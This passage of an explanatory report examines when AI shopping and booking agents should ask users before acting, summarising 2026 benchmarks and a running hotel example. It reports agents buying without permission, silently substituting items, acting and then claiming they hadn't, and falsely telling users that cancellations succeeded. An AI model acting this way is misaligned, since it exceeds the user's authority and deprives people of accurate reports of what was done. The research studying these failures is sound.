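Fifteen people then judged whether an agent should refuse to buy, confirm first or buy automatically. One person judged all 270 cases and the others judged 60 each, giving 1,110 labels. Each annotator played a customer described on a card, so their answers show what people think they would allow, not what they do with their own money. Two of them had co-written the paper, but leaving them out didn't change the main findings.

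Even when everything about an offer was ideal, 37 of 63 labels were against letting the agent buy without asking. The paper cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase by itself.

Shimizu and colleagues gave the same cases to sixteen language models. The models bought the product in 39% to 87% of the cases where an annotator had withheld permission, which the researchers call *overreach*. The instructions encouraged overreach by stating that the customer had delegated the purchase and didn't want unnecessary messages. The exact rates may therefore not apply to real shops, but the experiments show which warning signs the models overlooked.

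The models respected a stated spending limit, buying in only 0.4% of cases when the price was 20% over it. Below the limit, the price hardly affected whether they bought unless their instructions urged caution. Whether they could cancel mattered much less than it should have. They held back from 81% of non-refundable hotel bookings under the most cautious instructions, but only 10% under the most permissive.

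Many models also bought when the product information was missing or contradictory, and warnings of low stock made this more common. In 60% of these purchases, the model had reported that the evidence was inadequate, so better reading of the evidence wouldn't have prevented them. A separate model that checked only the evidence and turned doubtful purchases into questions stopped all of them. With the most permissive instructions, it asked 181 questions, compared with 657 for a policy of always asking. This test was easier than a real shop because the researchers had deliberately made the evidence either clear or inadequate.

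### Can an agent learn where the line is?

About half the time, two annotators judging the same case disagreed about what an agent may do, so Shimizu and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on each person's labels. After 30 to 40 labels, it predicted whether that person would allow an automatic purchase with a median accuracy of 0.79 (range 0.61 to 0.93).

The 79% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because most people usually said no. In a related comparison, always guessing each person's more common answer was right 68% of the time, and the most accurate personal model was right 82% of the time. Personal labels did help, and they worked better than choosing the best of 80 combinations of language model and instructions for each person.

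Training the model on clothing purchases didn't help it predict answers about hotels, or the reverse. When it had to choose among all three answers, it was right 83% to 91% of the time if it was trained and tested on the same kind of purchase, but 31% or 32% of the time if the kinds differed, which is about as often as random guessing. Only one annotator, a member of the research team, had judged enough cases for this test, so it is weak evidence about people in general. But the annotators as a group allowed automatic purchases in 50% of hotel cases and 25% of clothing cases, which also suggests that Ana's agent shouldn't treat permission to buy shoes as permission to book rooms.

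Learning her line this way might also take Ana more work than it saves. She would have to judge 30 or 40 hotel cases, and she may not book that many rooms in three years.

It is safer for the agent to remove the options it has no authority to take and apply the value-of-information rule to those that remain. It can still ask Ana for an exception. An agent that instead treated its lack of authority as one more disadvantage to weigh would exceed her $190 limit whenever it expected a large enough benefit. Whether the limit applied would then depend on the agent's own estimates, and Ana may have set the limit because she doesn't trust them.

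### What does asking cost?

Asking is also less useful if people approve whatever the agent suggests. If Ana says yes without thinking half the time, the question "Shall I book F?" is worth about $1.59 instead of $3.17, but it interrupts her just as much.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found that the commercial agents they examined relied heavily on repeated requests for approval, which can lead people to ignore warnings or grant too much. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. Ana's agent therefore has reason not to count twenty quick approvals as evidence that she likes its choices.

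Careless approval has causes other than the number of questions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group had to approve each action, another relied on an AI reviewer, and a third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

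People in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They let 148 unrequested actions through, 133 of which they had personally approved. Their block rate for these actions was 20 percentage points lower than in the group that had to approve every action, although they saw about 11 requests instead of 18. Perhaps setting rules made them feel protected, but the groups differed in several ways, so the study can't show the cause.

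Asking also takes time, and F may sell out while the agent waits for Ana's reply, leaving her with D, which is worse by $11.50 on average. If there is a 10% chance of this, asking is worth about $1.71 instead of $3.17. If the chance is above about 22%, asking does more harm than good, even if the message doesn't bother her at all. The agent can avoid this risk by reserving F with free cancellation before it asks.

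How the agent asks can change Ana's answer. If the agent lists G alongside D and F, G becomes a decoy that could make F look more attractive. The agent should leave G out, give the price and walking time for D and F, and tell Ana that A, B and C are full.

Requests for approval can also be too frequent or too hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent approve its own actions, often to avoid hundreds of requests. In 31, the agent asked users to approve a computer command without explaining what it would do to their files. "Approve booking reference 7719?" would likewise not tell Ana what she was agreeing to.

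People's replies may leave out what the agent most needs to know. In the study by Tang and colleagues, 43% of human participants' replies rejecting a faulty plan omitted the fact that would have corrected it. If Ana answers "not F", the agent still doesn't know whether she wants D or dislikes something about F that D shares. "Which of these two, or neither?" is a better question than "Is F all right?"

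### Limiting the number of questions

A simple way to limit how much the agent interrupts is to give it an *interruption budget*, a maximum number of questions per task. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested budgets with eight language models that handled customer-service requests from simulated users. They counted one unit for each question, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking, so a confusing and pointless question could count as three.

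| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Share of the benefit from asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 80% |

With these budgets, the agents kept 86% to 94% of their total score, but they could have earned much of it without asking anything. A single question preserved only about half of what asking had added. Questions beyond the third did bring only about half the average benefit per unit of attention.

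Telling the models to ask sparingly reduced the demand on users' attention by only 16%, much less than a fixed limit did. Zhang and colleagues also had the models check each proposed question against a record of what the user had already said. This reduced the demand by another 13% with little loss in results. Without the record, checking did more harm than good. On one shopping task, the check blocked useful questions because it treated the options on a product page as the customer's preferences. An agent could make the same mistake with Ana by treating a hotel's default of twin beds as her choice.

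An agent with a question budget may use its last question before the most important problem appears. If Ana allows one message and the agent uses it on D or F, it can't tell her an hour later that the meeting has moved. A budget therefore suits questions about preferences better than requests for permission. Zhang and colleagues didn't count confirmations required by the company's rules toward their budgets.

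An agent can also look for the answer before asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that doesn't know whether its records hold the missing information. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. In one example, there is a 60% chance that the records hold the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if they do. The person is available half the time, and a period of delay is ten times as bad as a search. If interrupting her is up to 15 times as bad as a search, the agent should ask at once. If it is 30 times as bad, the agent should ask after one failed search, and if it is 80 times as bad, after three.

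After asking, the agent in this example should keep searching until five searches have failed, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. An agent with other work may also gain by asking sooner, since the reply can arrive while it works. For example, Ana's agent could send its message about the hotel and then compare train tickets. The model assumes that the agent knows these probabilities and that every answer is correct, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern.

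Several agents may need the same person's attention. Wang and colleagues show that ranking each question by its own urgency isn't always best, because an urgent question can wait if its agent will probably find the answer itself. Conversely, one agent may have several people to ask. If Ana and two colleagues decide between D and F by majority, the agent can ask two of them and write to the third only if they disagree.

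### Which events should make the agent ask?

An agent won't always have good enough numbers for these calculations, so it also needs simpler signs that it should stop and ask.

Having no ranked option left is a good reason to ask, but not a decisive one. Ana has never compared D or F with anything, and she may never have authorized the agent to go beyond her list. But F is cheaper and closer than B. If she told the agent to find any suitable room under $190 and B was acceptable, asking about F gains little unless F lacks something she needs. A rule that the agent needn't ask while any ranked option remains is worse, because B may still have rooms after the meeting has moved across town.

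The agent should check why an option was lost whenever the reason could affect the remaining options. Suppose F gives no refunds and there is a 10% chance that the meeting has moved, which would make a room there useless. Learning whether the meeting has moved before booking saves $13 on average, about four times as much as learning whether Ana prefers D. If neither the organisers nor A's front desk can explain the loss, and the agent has some reason to suspect a change of plan, it should ask Ana about that first.

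Mistakes are more serious when an action is irreversible, because Ana can't correct them later. The annotators in the study by Shimizu and colleagues agreed most often about purchases they couldn't return, and nearly all wanted the agent to confirm first. But asking before every irreversible action would be tiresome, since even a bus ticket is often non-refundable. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes systems that consider both whether an action is reversible and how much damage it could do. The agent should judge waiting the same way, because losing the last room in town can be as hard to reverse as booking the wrong one.

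The agent most clearly needs to ask again when an option exceeds a limit. If Ana's employer pays at most $190, the agent must not book D without permission. But the annotators often disagreed about how much an agent could spend below a limit, so the agent can't tell from a price of $189 alone whether Ana would want it to ask.

When the agent has several plausible readings of what Ana wants, it should consider asking only if they lead to different hotels, such as D if she wants the closest and F if she wants the best value. This test doesn't need probabilities, so it is useful to an agent that estimates its own confidence poorly. But it can make the agent ask about trivial differences, such as when w is $8 and D is better than F by only $2.

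The agent should stop and ask whenever it lacks permission, including when it would exceed a limit, even if asking would bring little benefit. The other signs are reasons to look more closely at how much harm a mistake would do. Several weak signs together may justify a message even if none would alone, as when the agent finds a non-refundable room at a hotel Ana has never seen and doesn't know why A closed.

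### What if nobody answers?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent pause if the user doesn't respond to a request for approval. LookOut also gave up if the user ignored its question, but it waited longer when it was more confident that the user wanted help. Pausing is a sensible default for a purchase that can wait, such as shoes, but if Ana is on a plane and lands at midnight, it may leave her without a bed.

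The agent should first look for a step it can undo, such as reserving F with free cancellation or asking the hotel to hold a room for a few hours. It can also contact anyone else Ana has authorized to decide, such as a colleague travelling with her. These steps should stay within any spending limit she has set.

If no such step exists, the agent has to decide how long it can wait. Suppose F offers no refunds, D will stay available, and F has a 5% chance of selling out each hour. If Ana will reply in four hours, F has a 19% chance of selling out first, and waiting is slightly better than booking now. If she will reply in five hours, the chance is 23%, and the agent should book F now, provided it has the authority. If all the hotels are filling up, the agent should act much sooner, because Ana could lose far more than the difference between D and F.

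Ana's silence doesn't give the agent new authority. "I'll book D unless you object by six" is a fair message if she has already agreed to work that way, but not if she may be asleep or in the air. When the agent has no authority to choose a new hotel and waiting would leave her stranded, agency law's emergency rule may let it do what is necessary to prevent the loss. F would then be a better choice than D because it costs less and compares well with hotels she chose herself.

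The agent should tell Ana straight away that her three hotels were full, what it booked and why it didn't wait. If she can still cancel, the message should include the deadline. The agent should also withdraw any earlier question that no longer matters. Otherwise, she might land, read the oldest message first and start choosing between D and F when she already has a room.

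## What do current AI agents do when the preferred option is unavailable?

In tests published in 2026, AI agents often noticed that an option was missing, and they asked more questions than when it was available. But some replaced the item without telling the user, left it out, or kept searching for it until they ran out of steps.

The test closest to Ana's problem is *iPrefBench*. Ning and colleagues based it on iOSWorld, a simulated iPhone with 26 apps and the records of a fictional owner, Jordan Avery. Seven agents received a log of 3,051 past events, such as orders, payments and messages, and then carried out 130 tasks for Jordan. Each task left out some details. The agent could work out some from the log but had to ask a language model playing Jordan for others. In 13 tasks, the option Jordan preferred was unavailable.

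The best agent, Claude Opus 5, completed 91.6% of the required actions, such as making a restaurant reservation. But it got everything right in only 47.7% of tasks, because it often chose the wrong time, size or colour. It was right about 76% of the details it could find in the log and 51% of those it had to ask about. The weakest agent got everything right in 26.2% of tasks.

In the 13 tasks where the preferred option was gone, the agents asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual, and every agent did better on the details that only Jordan knew. Part of this increase may be because these tasks were more likely to require a question. Only 58.5% of all the tasks contained anything the agent had to ask about, so if all 13 of these did, that alone could explain an increase of about 1.7 times. Even with the increase, the agents asked only about one question for every two of these tasks, up from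 a usual rate of about 0.2 questions per task.

### The tumbler, the chicken and the steak

In one task, Jordan asks the agent to reorder an insulated tumbler. The old one was cream, according to the log. The agent finds the right model, suspects that cream is out of stock and sees that a colour called rose quartz is preselected on the shop's page. It taps "Buy Now" to see what happens, and the order goes through in rose quartz, although Jordan would have accepted black. The agent's final message tells Jordan that it has reordered the tumbler but doesn't mention the colour.

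This is a clear case of silent substitution. The agent didn't choose the replacement colour, because rose quartz was already selected on the page. Its message was accurate but incomplete, so Jordan had no reason to check the order before the parcel arrived.

In another task, Jordan wants the usual weekly groceries from Trader Joe's, which have always included mandarin orange chicken. The agent searches for it and finds nothing. It considers looking for other chicken products, but moves on to the gnocchi and places the order without any chicken, although Jordan would have accepted grilled chicken strips.

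An agent can also fail by continuing to search for an unavailable item. For example, Jordan asks for the same ribeye steak as in the last Costco order, but Costco has none. The agent tries ten different searches, browses the meat section twice and reaches its limit of 50 steps with an empty cart. Jordan would have accepted a New York strip from another familiar shop.

A short message such as "The cream tumbler is out of stock. Would you like black, rose quartz or nothing?" would have prevented the first mistake, and similar messages would have prevented the other two. The agents were capable of writing such messages, since nearly all the questions they did ask Jordan were clear and answerable. The main weakness of those questions was that they sometimes left out choices the agents could see on the screen, such as the colours in stock.

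### Four kinds of error

Ning and colleagues read all 175 failed attempts by Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B. They sorted the mistakes about Jordan's wishes by where the agent should have found the missing detail and whether it recognised there was a decision to make.

| Where the answer was | The agent didn't notice the decision | The agent noticed it but chose wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Only Jordan knew | *Silent default*: it booked flights on the dates the app had filled in | *Silent guess*: it ordered a car for four when there were five people |
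| In the log | *Missed inference*: it booked a table without the bar seating Jordan usually chooses at such places | *Wrong inference*: it recorded a run as the "usual morning workout", though Jordan had switched to cycling |

At least one of these errors appeared in 89% of Sonnet's failures and 84% of Qwen's. Few failures came only from trouble operating the apps.

A sold-out notice should help prevent silent defaults, since it shows the agent that it has a decision to make. It does less to prevent silent guesses. In its written reasoning, Qwen often considered whether to ask Jordan, then gave reasons to guess instead and guessed.

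Knowing more about the user didn't solve this either. With more of Jordan's log, Qwen got better at inferring preferences and asked fewer needless questions, but the share of details it obtained that only Jordan knew fell from 33.6% to 21.2%. An agent with years of Ana's bookings may likewise be too ready to guess what she would want tonight.

### Making agents ask first

The researchers then added a compulsory question phase. Before starting a task, the agent had to look for details it couldn't settle from the log and ask Jordan about them, though it could decide it had no questions.

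| | Sonnet 5, usual method | Sonnet 5, question phase | Qwen3.8-27B, usual method | Qwen3.8-27B, question phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks fully right | 39.2% | 53.8% | 26.2% | 35.4% |
| Details only Jordan knew that the agent asked for | 25.7% | 85.0% | 21.2% | 69.0% |
| Requests that were necessary | 60.4% | 42.5% | 70.6% | 60.9% |

Both agents got more tasks right but also bothered Jordan more. On average, Sonnet obtained about 0.5 more necessary details per task and made about 0.9 more needless requests. The extra requests may be worthwhile when booking an expensive hotel but not when buying groceries.

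The question phase also comes too early to deal with most missing options. The agent asks before it opens the shop, when it doesn't yet know that the cream tumbler is out of stock. Unless it also asked for a fallback, it will need to contact Jordan again.

### When the original request is impossible

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do after they discover that a request can't succeed. It adapts tasks that an agent could complete alone, in simulated versions of apps such as Amazon and Spotify, so that the agent needs the user's help. Of its 516 tasks, 102 are infeasible, for example because a product is out of stock or the user names an email address that doesn't exist.

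A language model played the user and revealed an acceptable alternative only if the agent explained the problem. To pass, the agent had to raise the problem and then achieve the new goal.

In one example, a user asks for two white T-shirts and the shop has only one. When the agent explains this, the user lists red, black and navy blue as their next choices, in that order, and asks for the best one available. The user already had a ranking but gave it only when the agent reported the shortage, and the agent could then apply the deletion rule.

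In other tasks, the user has made a mistake. One user wants the ticket for last weekend's flight to Tokyo, but the flight is this weekend. Pointing out a wrong date is different from finding a substitute, so the scores measure more than the ability to handle a lost option.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 tied for the best score on the infeasible tasks, at 61.8%. Each task came in three versions with different details, and both models got all three right for only 44.1% of tasks. They earned these scores by writing code to operate the apps. When they called the apps' functions directly, Opus scored 25.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 28.4%. A model's good result is therefore weak evidence of how a booking agent built on it will behave.

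The two leading agents raised the problem with the user in about 80% of the infeasible tasks. When a task was possible but ambiguous, they asked the necessary question in only 51% to 62% of cases. This supports the finding by Ning and colleagues that agents respond better to an obvious obstacle than to uncertainty they have to recognise for themselves.

Asking wasn't always enough. In about a fifth of the infeasible tasks, the agents explained the problem and still failed. Chen and colleagues describe five common errors across their tasks:

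- The agent doesn't notice that anything is wrong.
- It notices but invents the missing information.
- It asks a question too vague for the user to answer usefully.
- It follows the user's reply but forgets part of the original request.
- It asks several questions at once and mixes up the answers.

An agent could easily forget Ana's original request. If she replies "book F", it still has to remember her dates and her employer's spending limit.

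To see how much of the difficulty came from dealing with the user, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 all the user's answers in advance, which raised its score across all 516 tasks from 41.8% to 78.1%. When they made the user refuse to answer, its score was 12.8%. On the infeasible tasks alone, having the answers in advance raised the score from 61.8% to 80.4%, a smaller gain, probably because GPT-5.5 was already asking about most of those problems.

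*AcCoRD* tests similar negotiations in shopping and travel. For example, one user wants strawberry protein powder but would settle for vanilla, and another wants a hotel for under $300 a night but would pay up to $400. The travel tasks include a decoy that meets all the user's other preferences but not the fallback, so an agent that didn't ask about the fallback couldn't reliably identify the right booking.

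The best of the five models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied all of a user's preferences less than 30% of the time. Preferences for unavailable options were among the hardest to satisfy, along with those that users formed only during the conversation. Instructing the models to think about their uncertainty before each step didn't improve the results. These were older models, so current agents would probably score higher.

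### When the right choice is to book nothing

Sometimes none of the remaining options is acceptable. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) includes such cases among its 192 booking situations, which range from flights to plumbers. The user told the agent to book the cheapest option that met the requirements and stayed within a budget, or to book nothing and say so if no option qualified. No option qualified in 12% of the test situations. Unlike Ana's ranking, the user's instructions specify which options are acceptable.

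Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Across all the test situations, their success rates ranged from 2% to 82%. To succeed, a model also had to protect the user's private details, ask for permission when the instructions required it and report truthfully.

A simple rule-based program succeeded every time without asking a needless question. It was helped by instructions that applied to any set of options and by a vocabulary that linked each requirement to the features in the listings. This shows that the agents had enough information to succeed, but the program would struggle with a vague request from a real traveller.

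Models that succeeded more often asked fewer needless questions, with a correlation of −0.67 across the 17 models. This was partly because the smallest models got stuck repeating the same question, but the correlation was still −0.61 without the two that did this most. The more successful models also asked more of the necessary questions. A program that never asked succeeded only 51% of the time. One that asked before every step succeeded every time, but it made 2.12 needless requests per booking.

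The question phase in *iPrefBench* made agents both more successful and more annoying. This doesn't contradict the correlation, because the experiment changed how much a given model asked, while the correlation compares different models. The better models were better at judging which questions they needed, and telling a model to ask more can't give it that judgment. When Liu told two models to ask whenever they were unsure, they improved by 3 and 4 points, too little to rule out chance.

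### Stopping too late

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested more broadly whether agents stop when they should. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and stop on the other, which differs in a single detail that makes it wrong to go ahead. The agent passes only if it gets both right, so an agent that always refuses scores zero. Asking the user for clarification counts as stopping.

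The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. The table shows the models' average on each of the eight reasons to stop, with examples of how these reasons might arise for Ana.

| Reason to stop | Average score | A case with Ana |
|---|---|---|
| The agent lacks a tool it needs | 67% | It has no access to the hotel's booking system |
| A tool fails | 56% | The payment page crashes |
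| A risk emerges during the task | 55% | The room at F turns out to have a broken lock |
| A detail is missing | 51% | Ana hasn't given her dates |
| The instruction is ambiguous | 39% | "Change my booking" could mean the hotel or the date |
| The stakes are high | 36% | The hotel wants a large payment with no refund |
| The requirements conflict | 33% | Ana wants a room under $150 within five minutes' walk, and no hotel offers both |
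| The evidence conflicts | 28% | The hotel's website shows free rooms but the booking app shows none |

None of these is exactly a sold-out option, but losing an option can lead to several of them. The models did fairly well in the scenarios closest to a plain "no rooms" notice, where a tool is missing or fails. They did much worse when they had to notice that two pieces of information conflicted. An agent may therefore handle a full hotel correctly and still miss that Ana's meeting has moved.

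The order of an agent's actions also matters. In one example, a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure. The agent cancels first and then finds no suitable seat, leaving the user without a flight. In a related task with contradictory instructions for the new booking, seven models cancelled the old flight before they pointed out the contradiction. Ana's agent should make sure it can book B before it gives up a reservation at A.

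When a task called for stopping, the agents stopped and explained why in 59.9% of attempts. They went ahead in 19.7%. In 17.8%, they stopped without clearly refusing or asking for help. In the remaining 2.6%, or 115 attempts, they acted and then claimed that they hadn't.

Some reasons to stop became visible only during the task. In 74% of the failures in these cases, the agent had seen the problem and continued. The agents needed a rule to stop once they found a problem. Better searches wouldn't have prevented these errors or the doubtful purchases in the study by Shimizu and colleagues.

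### Do some agents hide changes more than others?

*AgentHabit* compared how 18 models handled 86 everyday requests, each repeated three times. When the user's requirements couldn't all be met, most GPT and Claude models explained the conflict and suggested an alternative. Qwen's models, and especially Google's, more often broke or changed a requirement without making this clear, as did some smaller GPT and Claude models.

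These tendencies were much the same across different sets of tasks, so they may carry over to hotel bookings. But the tasks were requests for advice and plans, and an agent that is open about a compromise in a travel plan might still hide one in a purchase. A language model also did most of the judging, and on a sample it agreed with the majority of human judges 83.5% of the time.

The GPT models' good record in *AgentHabit* doesn't guarantee that other OpenAI models will behave as well. In the study by Liu and colleagues, OpenAI's models made up about a third of those tested but accounted for 59 of the 115 attempts in which an agent acted and then claimed it hadn't. Most of these OpenAI models were older than the ones in *AgentHabit*, which may explain part of the difference.

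Asking an agent how it behaves doesn't help much either. The models' self-descriptions matched their most common behaviour on only about half of the 23 habits the researchers measured.

An agent's final message can also be false. Liu had models cancel subscriptions through websites that tried to discourage cancellation with special offers and extra pages. The models failed to cancel in 440 attempts, and in 184 of these they told the user that they had succeeded. More than half of the false reports came from the smallest model, but six others also made them. Ana should therefore receive the hotel's own confirmation along with the agent's summary, since the confirmation would show a changed hotel or date even if the agent didn't mention the change.

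### Outdated preferences

An agent may also fail because it remembers something no longer true. In ten of the *iPrefBench* tasks, Jordan's recent behaviour differs from an older habit. For example, Jordan used to choose window seats but now chooses aisle seats. The agents got fewer of Jordan's preferences right in these tasks than in the test as a whole.

In *SovereignPA-Bench*, outdated memories caused much less trouble. Liu gave the models a list of the user's preferences with dates, and added an older entry that contradicted the current one. The share of bookings that broke the current requirement rose only from 19% to 21%, which could easily be chance.

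The difference may be that Liu's users stated their new preferences, whereas Jordan's agents had to detect a change in behaviour. If Ana writes "I now prefer quiet hotels", an agent will probably follow the new instruction, but if she just starts booking quiet hotels, it may keep relying on her older bookings.

The agents in *SovereignPA-Bench* did worse when the latest note said that the user was undecided and wanted to be asked before the agent booked. They asked in only 46% of these cases. Agents that settle an open question themselves may be more dangerous than agents that follow an old preference.

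Both tests gave the agent all the relevant records. In practice, many agents store memories in a separate database and retrieve only those that seem relevant. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests such systems, including on preferences the user has since changed or reversed. The paper also examines four earlier tests of memory. The system failed to find the information it needed and answered wrongly in 47% to 66% of all cases. It found the information but still answered wrongly in only 6% to 14%. Ana's agent might follow the newer of two lists whenever it sees both, yet book the wrong hotel because it retrieved only the old one.

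Memories can also influence unrelated decisions. Xiang and colleagues asked models factual questions with and without a remembered remark that pointed to a wrong answer. The remark cut one model's accuracy from 56.1% to 40.2%. Similarly, if Ana once mentioned that the old venue was convenient, an agent might overlook a notice that the meeting has moved.

### What can simulated users show?

None of these tests involved a real purchase, and in the interactive ones a program or a language model played the user. Researchers checked whether these simulated users kept to their roles. In *iPrefBench*, 86 of 89 replies used the right information and answered only what the agent had asked. In *AppWorld-UL*, only 4 of 312 replies were wrong.

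Those checks show that the simulated users followed their instructions, but not that they behave like people. The simulated users reply at once and don't get tired of questions, whereas an earlier study found that real people often leave out the fact an agent most needs. The tests may therefore make asking questions look more useful than it is. They may also make agents look less capable in one respect, since a real customer might volunteer a second choice that Jordan was told to withhold.

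Simulated users also have fixed tastes. Jordan would accept a black tumbler, so the rose quartz one counts as a failure, although a real owner might have liked it. The agent should have mentioned the colour whether or not the owner liked it.

The 13 *iPrefBench* tasks with a missing option are too few to rank the agents. If an agent got 6 of them right, its score would be 46%, but its true success rate on similar tasks could be anywhere from about 20% to 75%. All 13 also concern the same fictional person. The finding that every agent did better on details it had to ask about is stronger, because it doesn't depend on one agent's score. The tumbler, chicken and steak cases show that these failures happen, but not how often.

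Stronger models have come out since these tests, so the scores may be out of date, but newer models don't always get better at recognising when to stop. Liu and colleagues compared generations within four model families. Newer Claude models were better at recognising when to stop by 13 percentage points, and newer Gemini models by 22. Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at completing tasks but worse at recognising the ones they shouldn't complete.

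## What should be asked at the start, in case options disappear?

The T-shirt buyer in *AppWorld-UL* had backup colours in mind from the start, but the agent learned them only when the shop ran short of white. Waiting worked because the buyer was there to answer. Ana may be on a plane when A fills up, so her agent should ask about fallbacks while she is still at her desk.

A few questions would settle most of the cases in which her ranking alone left the agent guessing:

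| Question | Ana's answer | What the agent can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Which hotels would she take rather than the late train home? | A and B, but not C | Leave C alone even if it is the last one free |
| Why did she put A first? | The short walk | Measure the walks again if the meeting moves |
| What else would do if A and B are full? | Any hotel within 15 minutes' walk | Book F, which she has never seen |
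| When should the agent book nothing? | If the meeting goes online | Stop without waiting for her |
| How much may it spend without asking? | $190 a night | Rule out D |
| How long do these answers hold? | Until Friday noon | Ask again after that |

The first question finds which hotels Ana would take over the train, her outside option. *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments* proves that pairing each option with the outside option reveals exactly which ones a person accepts, without revealing how she ranks them. Ana would choose between A and the train, then B and the train, then C and the train. Offering her all three hotels and the train at once would reveal only her favourite. No set of such choices reveals exactly her best two acceptable hotels and nothing more. This limit matters for a survey that must protect privacy, but Ana's agent can learn a little extra.

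Ana's answer about substitutes describes a kind of hotel instead of naming one, so it covers hotels that neither she nor the agent has heard of. Together with the $190 limit, it rules out D and G and leaves F. But a hotel above a nightclub would also fit the description. That risk is smaller if Ana names a hotel she has looked at herself, but that hotel may fill up, so it makes sense to ask her for both a description and a named hotel.

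A condition for cancelling is useful only if the agent can check it. The agent can use "unless the meeting goes online" if the organisers will tell it whether the meeting has moved online, so it should also ask Ana whom to call.

### How many names are enough?

Suppose each hotel has a 30% chance of being full, independently of the others. If Ana names one hotel, there is a 30% chance the agent can't book it. If she names three, the chance that all of them are full is 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

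Each extra name is less likely to be needed. The agent uses the third only if the first two are full and the third is free, which happens 6.3% of the time. It uses a fourth 1.9% of the time. Ana may reasonably feel that a fourth hotel isn't worth looking up.

Hotels often fill up for the same reason, though. Suppose a trade fair fills the whole town 20% of the time, and otherwise each hotel is full 12.5% of the time. Each hotel is still full 30% of the time overall, but extra names now do much less good:

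| Hotels named | All full, if independent | All full, with the trade fair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 20.0% |

A fourth hotel in the same town would barely reduce the risk. A fourth option that the fair doesn't affect, such as a hotel one train stop away, would cut the risk to about 6% if it too were full 30% of the time. The agent should therefore ask for at least one fallback that the most likely cause of trouble wouldn't affect. For example, a booking system failure could rule out three hotels from the same chain, and a strike could cancel three flights on the same airline.

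### How long should each member's list be?

A group has the same problem, because every member's list can run out. Oren, Filmus and Boutilier (2013), in *Efficient Vote Elicitation under Candidate Uncertainty*, worked out how many candidates each voter must list if each candidate is independently available with some fixed probability. They wanted the short lists to elect the same winner as complete rankings would.

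Under plurality, which elects the option with the most first places, a short list from each voter is enough as long as at least one name on it is still available. If each option is missing 30% of the time, all k names on one voter's list are missing with probability 0.3^k. For n voters, the chance that this happens to any of them is at most n × 0.3^k. To keep that chance under 1%, each member of a committee of ten would need to list six names, and each member of a group of 100 would need to list eight. The required length grows slowly with the number of voters because each extra name cuts the risk by 70%.

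The Borda count, which gives points for every position in a ranking, needs much longer lists. Suppose two people rank seven restaurants, one as a, b, c, d, e, f, g and the other as g, f, c, e, d, b, a. Restaurant c wins with 8 points, and no other has more than 6. But if each person lists only their top two, c doesn't appear at all, even though every restaurant is open.

Filmus and Oren proved in *Efficient Voting via The Top-k Elicitation Scheme* that, with many voters who rank at random, the list each voter must give for a Borda count grows in proportion to the number of candidates. The lists can be much shorter under a rule that gives one point for first place, a half for second, a third for third and so on, because the lower places count for little.

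Real voters don't rank at random, and the more they agree, the fewer names each needs to give. Oren and colleagues simulated elections with 10 candidates, each available half the time, and 100 to 5,000 voters whose rankings varied around a shared order. Knowing each voter's top three was almost always enough to find the right winner under both plurality and Borda. When the voters agreed more closely, one name was enough.

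A family can't rely on that result. With hundreds of similar voters, the count can ignore people whose lists have run out, because others with much the same tastes remain. In a family of three, each member has a one in eight chance of losing all three names on her list if half the options disappear, and nobody else's list can substitute for it.

An agent can also ask different members different questions. Lu and Boutilier (2020), in *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice*, choose each question to reduce the largest error the group could still make. In their tests, the method found a good or even optimal winner after voters stated only a small part of their rankings. But a method that stops once it finds the winner may collect little information about who should come next. If the winner might withdraw, the agent should keep asking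 until it also knows who would win after a withdrawal.

Some short questions don't collect the information the voting rule needs. Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz (2024), in *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes*, prove that asking each voter about only some of the candidates can't always identify the plurality winner, however many voters answer. For example, suppose we know only how many voters prefer each option to each other option. If two people rank abc and cba, every pair is tied one to one. Every pair is also tied if they rank bac and cab, but a has one first-place vote in the first case and none in the second.

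### Asking about hotels or about reasons

The agent can ask Ana about attributes ("How far are you willing to walk?") or about items ("Would you rather have A or B?"). In *When and How to Ask*, Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026) showed 328 people eight conversations with a recommendation program and had them choose the program's next question. People mostly preferred attribute questions when the user's wishes were vague, and item questions once they were more definite.

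Neither kind of question seemed enough alone. Only 21% of participants thought attribute questions would work in every situation, and only 25% thought item questions would. The researchers then had people label conversations about films, and for 47% of the turns that called for a question, the label was a mixture of the two. These results show which questions people like, but not whether those questions lead to better choices after an option disappears.

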